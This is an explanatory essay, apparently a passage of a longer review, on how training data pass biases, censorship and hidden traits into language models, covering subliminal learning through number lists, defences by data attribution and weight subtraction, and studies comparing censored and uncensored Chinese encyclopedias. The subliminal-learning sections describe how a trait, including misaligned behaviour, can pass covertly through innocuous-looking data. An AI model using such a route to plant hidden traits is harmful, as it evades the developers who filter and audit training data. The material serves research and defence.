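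Deleting explicit mentions would do nothing here, because there are none. A filter that examines one document at a time would find only distances, or single flips. Similarly, a model can learn that most nurses are women from thousands of sentences about individual nurses, even if no sentence in the corpus says so. This may partly explain why Nadkarni and colleagues' models went on learning facts after the researchers had replaced every document that contained both halves of a fact.

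Under Deeb and Roger's criterion, a deletion works only if the remaining text as a whole carries no information about the answer. This is much stricter than requiring that no remaining sentence state the answer. It also affects unlearning, because a model could infer a removed fact again if a developer continues training it on text full of hints.

### How much can a model infer?

Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable. Results varied between training runs and with the wording of the question, and were worse for complicated structures. Models trained on examples of a simple function, such as x + 14, could often write out its definition, but did poorly when the data mixed two functions without naming either. The training sets also made the task easier than ordinary pretraining text would, where hints are scattered among irrelevant documents, because they contained little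 besides the relevant examples and usually gave the hidden thing a label.

The researchers concluded that models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they gave to both, so this conclusion may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

The design is also limited, because GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there and only had to match a new label to a familiar city. Reconstructing an event that no document names would be harder. Stereotypes seem easy enough to reconstruct, though, because they are simple rates and the words for them are common.

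### Owls in lists of numbers

In both routes so far, a careful reader could in principle find the evidence, by noticing the dialect or plotting the distances. Subliminal learning seems to leave nothing to read. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, followed their procedure closely:

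1. Take a model and give it a trait, for example with an instruction that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. Discard any answer that isn't a plain list of whole numbers below 1,000, and keep 30,000.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on those lists.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often than it did before. With Llama 3.1 8B, some students chose the teacher's animal almost every time.

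Associations can also pass through data other than numbers. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) transmitted animal preferences through lists of first names, minerals and musical instruments, and through summaries of news stories. They used word rules and a second model acting as a judge to remove any reference to the animal. The strength of the effect was erratic, with a love of whales passing through the summaries almost perfectly and a love of giraffes not at all. More worryingly, researchers have also transmitted misaligned behaviour this way.

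A student can pick up a teacher's preference without reading the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the student wrote its own lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The preference was clearly transmitted in 17 of 48 combinations of model, animal and type of list. The shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%, and the animals that students named when asked hardly changed.

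### Why the student must start from the same weights

The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. According to Egan and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simplified calculation shows why the content of the output doesn't matter.

Let τ be the teacher's task vector, and suppose that it is small. Let J be the matrix that records how the model's outputs on some text respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jτ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, with step size η, its weights change by

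Δ = η JᵀJτ.

The part of this change that points along τ is

τ·Δ = η ‖Jτ‖²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the text is about, the student moves towards the teacher or stays level with it. A student that starts from other weights has a different matrix, J′. The expression becomes η (J′τ)·(Jτ), which may be positive, negative or zero, so nothing pulls this student towards the trait in particular.

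The calculation covers teachers whose weights have changed. A teacher with only an added instruction has the same weights as the student, so the theorem doesn't strictly explain why its trait also passes on. The experiments do agree with the theorem about different models. When Kim and Choi used judges from another model family, they detected no transfer, although the judges' preferences still affected their scores and favoured different strings.

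### Noise, steering or meaning

Researchers disagree about what the lists of numbers contain. Hadley and Gultepe argue that they contain accidental links, in which "cat" and certain numbers happen to interfere with each other inside the network for no reason that a person could recognise. The alternative is that the links are meaningful. For example, a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. To test this, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights, which should blur meaningful links and create more accidental ones, and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

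This would also explain why the effect requires shared weights, since another model would have different accidental associations. It fits reports that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect.

Blank and colleagues (2026) propose instead that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed vector added to its activations that pushes it towards the trait. Consistent with this, when Hadley and Gultepe created the teacher with such a vector, the student's activations shifted in nearly the same direction as that vector, at the same layer. When they created the teacher with an instruction, they found no such match, although the trait passed on just as well.

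The third account, log-linearity (Aden-Ali and colleagues, 2026), is named for the idea that log-probabilities combine roughly linearly. The paper's experiments create the effect by selecting examples from an ordinary dataset. If that is right, a biased selection of harmless documents could be enough, even if nobody with the trait wrote them.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, provide the best evidence that the transfer is not purely accidental. They measured how data from each of 30 teachers changed the student's probability of all 30 traits in the same category. Data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and traits with related meanings tended to rise together. This clustering would be hard to explain if similar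 instructions left unrelated traces, as Hadley and Gultepe suggest.

Zhao and Zhong also took the change in activations that an instruction caused in the teacher and added it to an untrained student. The effects correlated with the real transfer at between 0.35 and 0.81, depending on the setting, which supports some version of the steering account even for teachers that were only given an instruction. Plausibly, the link between a trait and particular numbers is arbitrary, but similar traits share much of it. Testing a student only for the teacher's trait can therefore miss what the student has learned.

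### Looking for the guilty numbers

If nobody can recognise the harmful examples by reading them, perhaps their effect on training will give them away. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. For an example z and a test answer q, such as "dog" in reply to a question about favourite animals, the estimate is

influence = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q).

Each ∇L is a gradient, which describes how training on that text would adjust the weights. H corrects for how sensitive the model is to different adjustments. The influence is high if learning from z pushes the weights in the same direction as learning to answer "dog".

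*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, September 2026) tested this on three models with three animals each. The method worked best for Qwen2.5-3B with a preference for dogs. Training on the 30% of lists with the highest influence had the full effect, and removing the highest-ranked lists pushed the preference below the original model's. The ranking separated the lists much less clearly for elephants in the same model. In OLMo-3-7B, ranking whole lists was almost useless except for dogs.

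Ranking single tokens was more reliable, at least with EK-FAC, the most careful of the three approximations tested. But it still usually did worse than masking "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. Both approaches require knowledge that a developer may not have. Attribution needs a target answer, so someone must already suspect a preference for dogs, and finding divergence tokens requires a set of comparison teachers.

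Egan and colleagues avoid this by looking at the weights. They fine-tune the same base model on several datasets from one teacher, and assume that the trait changes the weights in much the same way each time, while useful skills vary by task. They estimate the trait's direction as proportional to S⁻¹m, where m is the average weight change and S measures how the changes vary together.

Suppose training on four datasets moves the weights along the trait's direction by 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9, and along a skill's direction by 1, 1, 5 and 5. The skill has a larger average than the trait (3 versus 1) but also a much larger variance (4 versus 0.01). Dividing each average by its variance gives 0.75 for the skill and 100 for the trait, so the estimated direction is almost entirely the trait.

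Subtracting the student's component along this direction removed the animal preference with little loss of skill at the task. Subtracting several times too much brought the preference back and damaged the model, a known risk with task vectors. The tests measured only one model's answers, so they can't show whether the trait was gone from the weights. The method also needs several datasets from a teacher that has the same trait in all of them.

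### A fragile effect

Subliminal learning is easy to disrupt. Egan and colleagues cite two groups who found that the trait disappears when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) differs between training and testing. In their own experiments, students trained on written-out reasoning showed little of the trait until the test question also asked for reasoning. Having another model paraphrase the data can also destroy the signal.

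In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief and colleagues went further and attributed the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small additional matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Hadley and Gultepe, Egan and colleagues, and Zhao and Zhong all used LoRA, so their results can't rule out this explanation. The theorem about small training steps doesn't depend on LoRA, but it doesn't show that the effect would be large without it.

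### What defeats which method

| Route | What must be present | Removal that misses it | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | A feature that goes with the group in the training text | Training on prompts that name the group; word lists | Paired examples that vary only the proxy; an edit to activations that covers it |
| Scattered hints | Enough indirect evidence, and a model able to combine it | Deleting every explicit mention | Removing the related text too, at a cost in knowledge |
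| Unreadable traces | Usually, output or scores from a model with the trait and the same starting weights | Any filter that judges text by its content | A different base model; paraphrasing; subtracting the trait's direction from the weights |

Proxies are the hardest to avoid, because any corpus written by people links dialects, names and places with social groups. They are also the easiest to test for, once somebody has thought of them.

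Scattered hints limit how precise a deletion can be. The more thoroughly developers remove the evidence for a fact, the more neighbouring knowledge they also remove, and a model that is better at combining evidence will need a wider deletion.

The third route matters least for text that people wrote, unless the log-linearity account of document selection turns out to be right. It matters more when a developer uses a model to clean a corpus, as Shao and colleagues did to rewrite toxic passages. If the rewriting model has an unwanted slant and the next model starts from the same weights, the rewritten text could pass on the slant even if none of its sentences express it.

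## Measuring bias by comparing censored and uncensored text

Hofmann and colleagues could measure dialect bias fairly cleanly because the two tweets in each pair meant the same thing. No such pairs exist for censorship, since nobody knows what a censored newspaper would have printed if it had been free. Researchers therefore compare two existing collections, one of sanitised text (what remains after state censorship and self-censorship) and one of text from beyond the censor's reach. A contrast is the measured difference between the two collections, or between models trained on them. Before using a contrast to correct a larger corpus, researchers need to know how much of it comes from censorship and how many texts are needed to measure it.

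### Two Chinese encyclopedias

China has blocked all of Chinese Wikipedia since May 2015, and many people there use Baidu Baike instead. Baidu reviews every edit before publication and requires editors to register under their real names. It accepts only government media as sources on pages about sensitive subjects, such as national leaders. In 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, which makes it attractive as training data.

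Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared two ready-made sets of word2vec vectors, one trained on each encyclopedia. They chose ten groups of target words, such as "free speech" and "freedom of the press" for freedom, and measured whether each word t was closer to positive or negative words:

s(t) = average cosine with positive words − average cosine with negative words.

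They did this with two lists. One is a general dictionary of praise and criticism, and the other reflects themes of Chinese propaganda, with words for stability and prosperity on one side and chaos and decline on the other. The effect size is the average of s in the Baidu vectors minus the average in the Wikipedia vectors, divided by the standard deviation of s. It is on the same scale as Cohen's d, and a negative number means Baidu's vectors are less favourable.

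| Target words | Praise or criticism (p-value) | Stability or chaos (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.06 (0.60) | −0.62 (0.01) |
| Democracy | −0.56 (0.03) | −0.50 (0.05) |
| Elections | −0.33 (0.05) | −0.27 (0.13) |
| Protests and petitions | −0.09 (0.34) | −0.66 (<0.01) |
| People the Communist Party denounces | 0.50 (0.99) | −0.91 (<0.01) |
| Social control | 0.68 (0.01) | 0.70 (0.04) |
| Surveillance | 0.73 (<0.01) | 0.09 (0.32) |
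| The Communist Party | 1.39 (<0.01) | 1.05 (0.02) |
| Historical events | 0.27 (0.01) | 0.14 (0.19) |
| People the party honours | 1.17 (<0.01) | 0.59 (<0.01) |

Yang and Roberts had predicted the sign for each group, and 18 of the 20 results matched. Vectors trained on the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, differed from Wikipedia's by similar amounts. The effect for historical events may be small because the group mixes events the party celebrates, such as the Long March, with events it would rather play down, such as the Cultural Revolution and the Tiananmen protests of 1989.

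The odd result is for people the party denounces, including the Dalai Lama and the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Baidu's vectors link them more with chaos than Wikipedia's do, but also more with praise. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about them. For two thirds of these people, Chinese Wikipedia has more pages linking to them than Baidu Baike does, despite being much smaller. Scarcity would explain a weak association, but the p-values are one-sided, and 0.99 corresponds to about 0.01 in the unexpected direction, so something more systematic may be involved.

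A contrast can't measure associations with a subject that is missing from one of the texts, and censors often delete a subject instead of describing it unfavourably. Baidu Baike, for example, had no page on the activist Chen Guangcheng and returned an error when Yang and Roberts tried to create one on the "June Fourth Movement". They also had to drop six target words that didn't appear in both sets of vectors, and a word that censors had removed completely would be dropped for the same reason.

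Another weakness is that none of the ten groups consists of neutral words, such as kinds of furniture. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) found that many well-known associations in English word vectors look small once one measures neutral words too. Still, a general difference in tone between the encyclopedias couldn't easily make both democracy look worse and the Communist Party look better.

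### From word vectors to headlines

Yang and Roberts then tested whether the contrast would affect a program's output. They labelled about 5,000 ordinary Chinese news headlines by hand and trained sentiment classifiers on the positive and negative ones. The classifiers used the same training labels but different word vectors. Yang and Roberts tested them on about 12,600 Google News headlines that contained the target words.

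Overall accuracy was nearly the same with either encyclopedia, but the errors differed. The simplest classifier, naive Bayes, scored 76.8% with Baidu's vectors and 76.3% with Wikipedia's, and the best, a small neural network, scored 82.8% and 81.6%. With Baidu's vectors, naive Bayes rated headlines about freedom and about protests 0.13 lower on the sentiment scale than with Wikipedia's, and headlines about party leaders 0.06 higher. One headline reported that Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The human label and the prediction with Wikipedia's vectors were both positive, but the prediction with Baidu's was negative.

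The neural network, the better classifier, depended less on the choice of vectors. Its differences for freedom and protests shrank to 0.04 and 0.05. When Yang and Roberts included neutral headlines in training and testing, its differences for freedom, democracy, elections and protests were no longer distinguishable from zero, though party leaders still gained 0.08. The comparison measures a difference between two sources, and the uncensored source can also have errors. A headline that asked whether freedom was to blame for "cancel culture" got the correct negative label with Baidu's censored vectors but a positive one with Wikipedia's.

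### A detector that is right 99.98% of the time

In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) used the same two encyclopedias to train a detector for sanitised text. They fine-tuned a multilingual language model to distinguish 587,819 Baidu Baike articles, labelled "censored", from Chinese Wikipedia, labelled "uncensored". Its accuracy was 0.9998 on the 20% of articles they held back for testing.

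This score is too high for a detector that responds only to censorship. Both encyclopedias must contain many articles on subjects like mosses and football clubs, where a censor has nothing to change. To be right 9,998 times in 10,000, the detector has to identify the source of those articles too. It could do so from layout, stock phrases, typical subjects or mainland vocabulary. It might also have used the script, since Chinese Wikipedia contains text in both Simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, and Traditional characters, the standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Ahmed and colleagues describe converting chatbots' responses to Simplified characters, but don't mention doing so for the Wikipedia training text.

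They then tested the detector on news articles. It classified 93% of 3,007 from Chinese state media as censored and 87% of 2,032 from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored, an overall accuracy of 91%. Labeling every article censored would have been right 60% of the time. The error rate rose from about 1 in 5,000 on encyclopedia text to about 1 in 11 on news. Part of this increase probably comes from clues that exist only in the encyclopedias. But classifiers usually do worse on an unfamiliar kind of text, so the increase doesn't measure how much of the original accuracy came from such clues.

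Some of what the detector learned from encyclopedias carried over to news, and Ahmed and colleagues take the 91% as a sign that the detector responds to censorship and not just to differences between the encyclopedias. That is plausible, but state media and the *New York Times* also differ in region, subject matter and house style, and many of the *Times* articles are translations from English. A newspaper that came under censorship partway through its history would be a better test, because most of these features would stay the same.

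### The same question in two scripts

Ahmed and colleagues used the detector to look for censorship bias in chatbots. They wrote prompts of the form "Tell me about Xi Jinping" in both Simplified and Traditional characters. Because the wording was otherwise identical, differences between the answers reflect what a model has learned to associate with each script. In one example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese when written in Simplified characters, but described mass detention and genocide when written in Traditional characters.

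The sensitive topics included 582 keywords that Chinese platforms censor, 500 political prisoners and 65 others. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues used 491 random nouns with no political meaning. If the scripts differ on the sensitive topics but not on the nouns, censorship is a more likely cause than a general difference between the scripts.

They ran each prompt ten times on seven Western models between November 2024 and January 2025, then converted all the responses to Simplified characters. They expected responses to Simplified prompts to be:

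- more likely to count as censored according to the detector
- less opinionated, meaning a lower total of positive and negative sentiment
- less closely associated with opinionated adjectives, in vectors trained on the responses.

In the table, "yes" means a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. The first answer in each cell is for sensitive subjects and the second is for random nouns. Censorship bias should produce "yes / no".

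| Model and version | Detector | Opinion | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | yes / no | yes / yes | yes / no |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | no / yes | yes / no | no / no |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (002) | yes / no | yes / yes | no / no |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (002) | yes / no | no / no | no / yes |
| Llama 3.2 | yes / yes | no / no | no / no |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | no / no | yes / no | yes / yes |
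| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | no / no | no / no | yes / yes |

Only 6 of the 21 cells have the expected pattern. Sensitive subjects produced a significant difference in 11 cells and random nouns in 7. When Ahmed and colleagues also gave the instruction in English and asked for an answer in one script or the other, sensitive subjects produced 9 significant differences and random nouns 11, which is the reverse of what censorship predicts.

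The detector classified almost none of the two Claude models' responses to Simplified Chinese prompts as censored, but a substantial share of their responses to Traditional Chinese prompts. It was probably reacting to some feature of the answers other than censorship, since Claude is unlikely to have absorbed mainland censorship mainly through the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

Ahmed and colleagues also compared how often the models refused prompts in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, and counted a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias. Six of the seven models showed a significant difference, but four of those six refused Traditional prompts more often. In total, the models refused 9,835 times in Traditional and 7,850 times in Simplified. The link between these differences and censored training text is unclear.

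Their conclusion that every model showed censorship bias is therefore stronger than the results support. The evidence is reasonably good for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models, where the detector found a difference on sensitive subjects and none on nouns. Even there, a significant result for one set and not for the other doesn't prove that the two sets differ. A direct test would compare the size of the gap between scripts for sensitive subjects with its size for nouns. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that cultural differences and the amount of training text in each script could also contribute, and that they can't establish the cause without knowing the training data. All seven models are now about two years old.

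### What else a contrast contains

Some differences between the scripts have nothing to do with politics. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) found that most models it tested were better at choosing the right regional word for an everyday item when the prompt was in Simplified characters. The paper suggests that training data contain too few of the terms used in Taiwan. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.2 failed to answer in Traditional characters 975 times when asked to, and in Simplified characters 22 times.

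A contrast between collections of text contains at least four such ingredients besides censorship:

- House style: one encyclopedia may use longer introductions or different headings.
- Topics: one may have more pages on pop singers, the other more on foreign elections.
- Region: a mainland writer and a Taiwanese writer may use different words for the same thing.
- Authorship: real-name registration, for example, may attract different editors than anonymity does.

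Chinese Wikipedia, the uncensored side of the comparison, is also partly a product of censorship. Yang and Roberts cite a study which found that an earlier block of the site, in 2005, reduced contributions even from editors outside the mainland, apparently because they had fewer readers. Yang and Roberts call Chinese Wikipedia the closest available approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike, but say they can't isolate the effect of censorship.

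These factors also can't always be separated from censorship. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that social norms and literary traditions shape humour, sarcasm and indirectness in Chinese writing online, but the state also influences how people communicate. Real-name registration is partly a means of control, so a comparison that held authorship constant would hide some of the effect of censorship.

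A censored copy of an encyclopedia is easier to compare with its original than unrelated texts are, because style, topic and authorship are the same in both until an editor changes something. In June 2023 a group in Russia launched a copy of Russian Wikipedia and began editing it to comply with Russian law. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan et al., 2025) compares about 1.9 million of its pages with the originals. Editors had changed only 1.75% of the pages, and the text itself on 0.96%. But the changed pages accounted for about 14% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, and editors had altered 77.5% of the pages linked to both Ukraine and Russia.

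By these figures, political editing may account for very little of the difference between two encyclopedias. A detector that tried to distinguish the copy from the original by recognising only the political changes would label almost every page "original" and score about 50.5%, far below 99.98%. Baidu Baike's editors wrote under censorship from the start, so censorship may have affected far more of its text.

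Even this contrast isn't purely political. About 44% of the changed pages mainly involved reassigned territory, sanctions or the wording used for the invasion of Ukraine, while 18% had routine updates to templates and other metadata. The copy also started from freely written text, so it can't show the effects of self-censorship. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that 0.92% of the pages were missing from the copy or inaccessible, so they have no second version to compare.

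Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, matched texts by topic and date instead. They continued training an older open model, Llama 2 13B, on one of three Chinese collections: newspaper articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics from the same dates, and random web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model was asked questions in Chinese about China's politics. Almost 80% of the time, its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The other two collections also made its answers more favourable, but by less.

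The matched news rules out topic and date as explanations for the extra effect of the scripted articles. But both collections come from state-controlled media, so the comparison also removes the effects of censorship that they share. It therefore measures the effect of government scripts rather than of censorship as a whole.

The scripted articles also made the model's answers in Traditional Chinese more favourable, presumably because the two scripts share many characters. So if sanitised text affects a chatbot's answers in both scripts, comparing those answers will underestimate the effect.

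Waight and colleagues also tested a commercial chatbot, GPT-3.5, by asking it the same questions in Chinese and English. Research assistants compared the answers after translation into one language. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, which served as the control, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. This was a better control than Ahmed and colleagues' random nouns, which often did not give the result expected of a control.

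### How many texts it takes

A contrast can also be wrong simply because it comes from too few texts. Suppose that a model turns each text into a vector of d numbers, such as its average activation at one layer. A researcher averages the vectors of n censored texts and n uncensored ones, then subtracts one average from the other. Let δ be the true difference, which they would get with unlimited text, and let D be the difference they measure. The calculation assumes that:

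- the texts are independent of one another
- every coordinate varies from text to text with the same variance σ², independently of the other coordinates
- d is large, so that the random error has a predictable length and is nearly at right angles to δ.

Averaging n texts leaves an error with variance σ²/n in each coordinate. Subtracting two such averages gives 2σ²/n, because the errors are independent and their variances add. Over all d coordinates, the squared length of the error averages 2dσ²/n, so the squared length of the measured difference averages

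|δ|² + 2dσ²/n.

*Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces* (Green, Hobbs and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general form of this result, in which the variances can differ between coordinates. Measured distances between groups therefore tend to be too large.

To find out whether D points the right way, take its cosine with δ, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for two vectors at right angles. Because the error is nearly at right angles to δ, D·δ is close to |δ|², and so

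cos² ≈ |δ|² / (|δ|² + 2dσ²/n).

Let d be 4,096, as in Llama 3.1 8B, with σ = 1 and |δ| = 2. With 100 texts per side, the squared length of the error is 2 × 4,096 / 100, or about 82, compared with 4 for the true difference. The cosine between the measured and true directions is √(4/86), or about 0.22, so the measured direction is mostly noise. With 10,000 texts per side, the squared length of the error falls to 0.82 and the cosine rises to 0.91.

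A researcher with 100 texts per side could easily miss the problem, because the measured difference would look large, with a length of about 9.3, more than four times the true length. Two random halves of a single collection would give about 9.1, so a simple check is to compare a contrast with the difference between random groups. Green and colleagues also give a correction that subtracts the estimated variance from the squared length. It makes the squared length right on average but leaves the direction as noisy as before.

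Adding text to only one side reduces the error only so far. The error is dσ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts on each side, so the smaller collection contributes most of it. With 100 censored articles and unlimited uncensored ones, the cosine would still be only about 0.30.

Copies don't count as new texts either. If ten newspapers each print the same 1,000 government scripts word for word, the resulting 10,000 articles contain no more information than the 1,000 scripts. With 1,000 distinct texts on each side, the cosine is 0.57. Similarly, Ahmed and colleagues' ten responses to each prompt are not independent observations, and if their tests treated them as independent, the p-values are too small.

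Matched pairs, such as the two versions of a Russian article, reduce the error because the two texts share much of their variation. If ρ is the correlation between the two versions in each coordinate, the error becomes 2dσ²(1 − ρ)/n. With ρ = 0.9, 1,000 pairs give the same error as 10,000 unpaired texts per side.

### When more text stops helping

Unlike noise, a difference in house style doesn't average out. Let s be the difference in style, and suppose that it is at right angles to δ. Then

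cos² ≈ |δ|² / (|δ|² + |s|² + 2dσ²/n).

If s has length 4, the cosine can't exceed √(4/20), or about 0.45, however much text the researcher collects.

| Texts per side | Cosine without a style difference | Cosine with a style difference of length 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.45 |

These lengths are invented. Nobody has measured δ and s separately for the two Chinese encyclopedias, but the detector's near-perfect score on them suggests that s is large.

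The style difference s may not be at right angles to the censorship effect δ. The angle between them might be 60 degrees, perhaps because official prose is both formal and favourable to the government. With unlimited text, the cosine would then rise to 0.76, but the contrast would overstate the effect of censorship along δ by a factor of two. At 120 degrees, the style difference would cancel the effect of censorship along δ, and the cosine would be zero.

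A researcher could estimate the style difference s from articles on subjects that nobody censors, then subtract it from the contrast on political subjects. The random nouns serve this purpose informally. Subtracting s adds noise, because the result depends on four averages instead of two, which doubles the error to 4dσ²/n. With 10,000 texts in each of the four groups, the cosine would be 0.84, still much better than 0.44. But the method works only if the style difference is the same for political subjects as for uncensored ones such as mosses. On Baidu Baike it probably isn't, because sensitive pages may cite only government media, and that rule is likely to change their style as well as their content.

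## Subtracting the measured difference from a large corpus or its model

Suppose that a researcher has two small collections of text on the same subjects, one sanitised and one free. There is also a much larger corpus, written under the same censorship, with no free counterpart. The researcher trains one small language model on each of the small collections. Let p_C(x) be the probability that the model of sanitised text gives to a text x, and p_U(x) the probability from the model of free text. The proposal is to correct the large corpus by giving each of its texts the weight

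w(x) = p_U(x) / p_C(x).

A text that is ten times as likely in free writing as in censored writing then counts ten times in training. Alternatively, the researcher trains a model on the unweighted corpus and applies the same ratio to its outputs, as Liu and colleagues did with toxicity.

To see when this would work, let f(x) be how common the text x would be in the large corpus without censorship, and let k(x) be the factor by which censorship changes that. The factor is below 1 for texts that censors delete or writers avoid, and above 1 for texts that a government orders newspapers to print. The actual frequency of x is then proportional to f(x)k(x). If the two small collections differ only by the same factor, w(x) is proportional to 1/k(x), and

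f(x)k(x) × 1/k(x) = f(x).

So the correction would be exact, given four premises:

- The contrast contains the effect of censorship and nothing else.
- Censorship changes the large corpus in the same way as it changed the small collection.
- Its effect adds to the rest of what a model learns (in logarithms, log f + log k), so that subtracting it leaves the rest alone.
- The suppressed material survives somewhere. If k(x) is zero, there is nothing to give a weight to.

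### Free text has its own slant

Censored and free collections also differ in house style, topics, region and authorship. These differences distort weights more than they distort a measured direction, because they multiply over the length of a text. If style alone leads the model of free text to assign each word of an article a 1% higher probability than the model of censored text does, an article of 1,000 words gets a weight of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Averaging the ratio per word would keep the weights reasonable, but they would no longer equal 1/k(x).

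A free press also has habits not worth copying into a corpus. Waight and colleagues compared chatbots' answers about 37 countries in English and in each country's own language, choosing languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little or were less favourable in the local language. They connect this less favourable tilt with research suggesting that competition between media creates demand for negative news. The result is only a correlation, but it suggests that subtracting the difference between a controlled press and a free one would remove official praise and also add some of the negativity that comes from commercial competition.

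In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that there is no value-neutral baseline to recover, because all training text reflects somebody's norms and omissions. The correction would at best make the large corpus resemble the free collection, including that collection's own norms and omissions.

### Does the bias look the same elsewhere?

Waight and colleagues also provide the best evidence of how much state-written text a large corpus contains. They searched 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set built from web pages, for long passages shared with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather it was close to the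 overall rate, so a single strength of correction can't suit every topic.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, where the surrounding text may look nothing like a newspaper. The matches also outnumbered documents from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1 and documents from Baidu by about 16 to 1. Of the two encyclopedias that researchers have compared, Chinese Wikipedia therefore makes up roughly 0.04% of this corpus and Baidu's encyclopedia at most 0.1%.

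A detector trained on a small contrast can replace the two small models, because its odds of "free" against "censored" estimate the same ratio. Ahmed and colleagues trained one such detector, *CensorshipDetector*, on the two encyclopedias. If it were used to clean a news corpus, dropping every state media article that it labelled as censored would leave only 7% of them. Nothing suggests that the remaining articles are uncensored, and some may just have subjects or styles that the detector associates with Wikipedia. The same rule would discard 13% of the articles from the *New York Times*.

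The form of censorship also varies by subject. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) distinguish events that the government suppresses completely, such as protests, from subjects such as Taiwan, which people may discuss if they keep to the official position. A contrast measured on protests would mostly reflect missing discussion and wouldn't help much in correcting the slant on Taiwan, nor would a contrast measured on Taiwan help much with the missing discussion of protests.

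Corrections may not carry over even between facts within one model. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, fitted corrections to 15 politically sensitive facts in Qwen3 models. The corrections fixed all 15 but only 11% to 39% of 16 other facts. The study is small and gives two conflicting figures (6.5% and 45%) for the share of facts one model got right beforehand, so it is unclear whether the other facts improved at all.

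### Slant that spreads

Ilharco and colleagues' image models give some support to the premise that the effects of censorship are added to the rest of what a model learns. Adding task vectors to those models worked much like averaging the outputs of separate models. But adding changes is easier than subtracting them, and political slant seems more entangled with other knowledge than skill at classifying images is.

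Waight and colleagues trained models on extra Chinese text. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied it and described China's socialist system as a form of democracy. The training changed how the model applied the word "democracy" as well as its tone, which could affect its answers about many other countries. The slant also spread to Japanese and, less strongly, Korean. A correction fitted to simplified Chinese might leave these side effects in place.

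Censorship can also interfere with abilities unrelated to politics. Lin reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, may stop reasoning step by step when a longer request contains a politically sensitive part. This missing reasoning is part of the effect of censorship, but comparing the wording of two newspapers would not reveal it.

None of this proves that subtraction would fail. Waight and colleagues trained models on scripted articles and on other state-controlled news about the same topics, which is most of what a direct test requires, but they did not subtract the difference and ask the same questions again.

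### A hundred copies of ten texts

The idea of choosing training text by a ratio of two models comes from Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*. They wanted a language model for a narrow domain, such as speeches in the European Parliament, but had only a limited amount of text from it. They therefore trained one model on that text and another on a sample of a large general corpus, then scored each sentence s of the general corpus by

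H_domain(s) − H_general(s),

where H is the average of −log p per word. A low score means that the sentence resembles the domain more than it resembles the general corpus. Training on the lowest-scoring sentences produced a better model of the domain than training on a random selection, and needed less text.

Moore and Lewis had an easier problem in one respect, because they wanted the text they selected to match the small collection in every way, including style. Someone correcting for censorship wants to match the collection only where censorship caused the difference.

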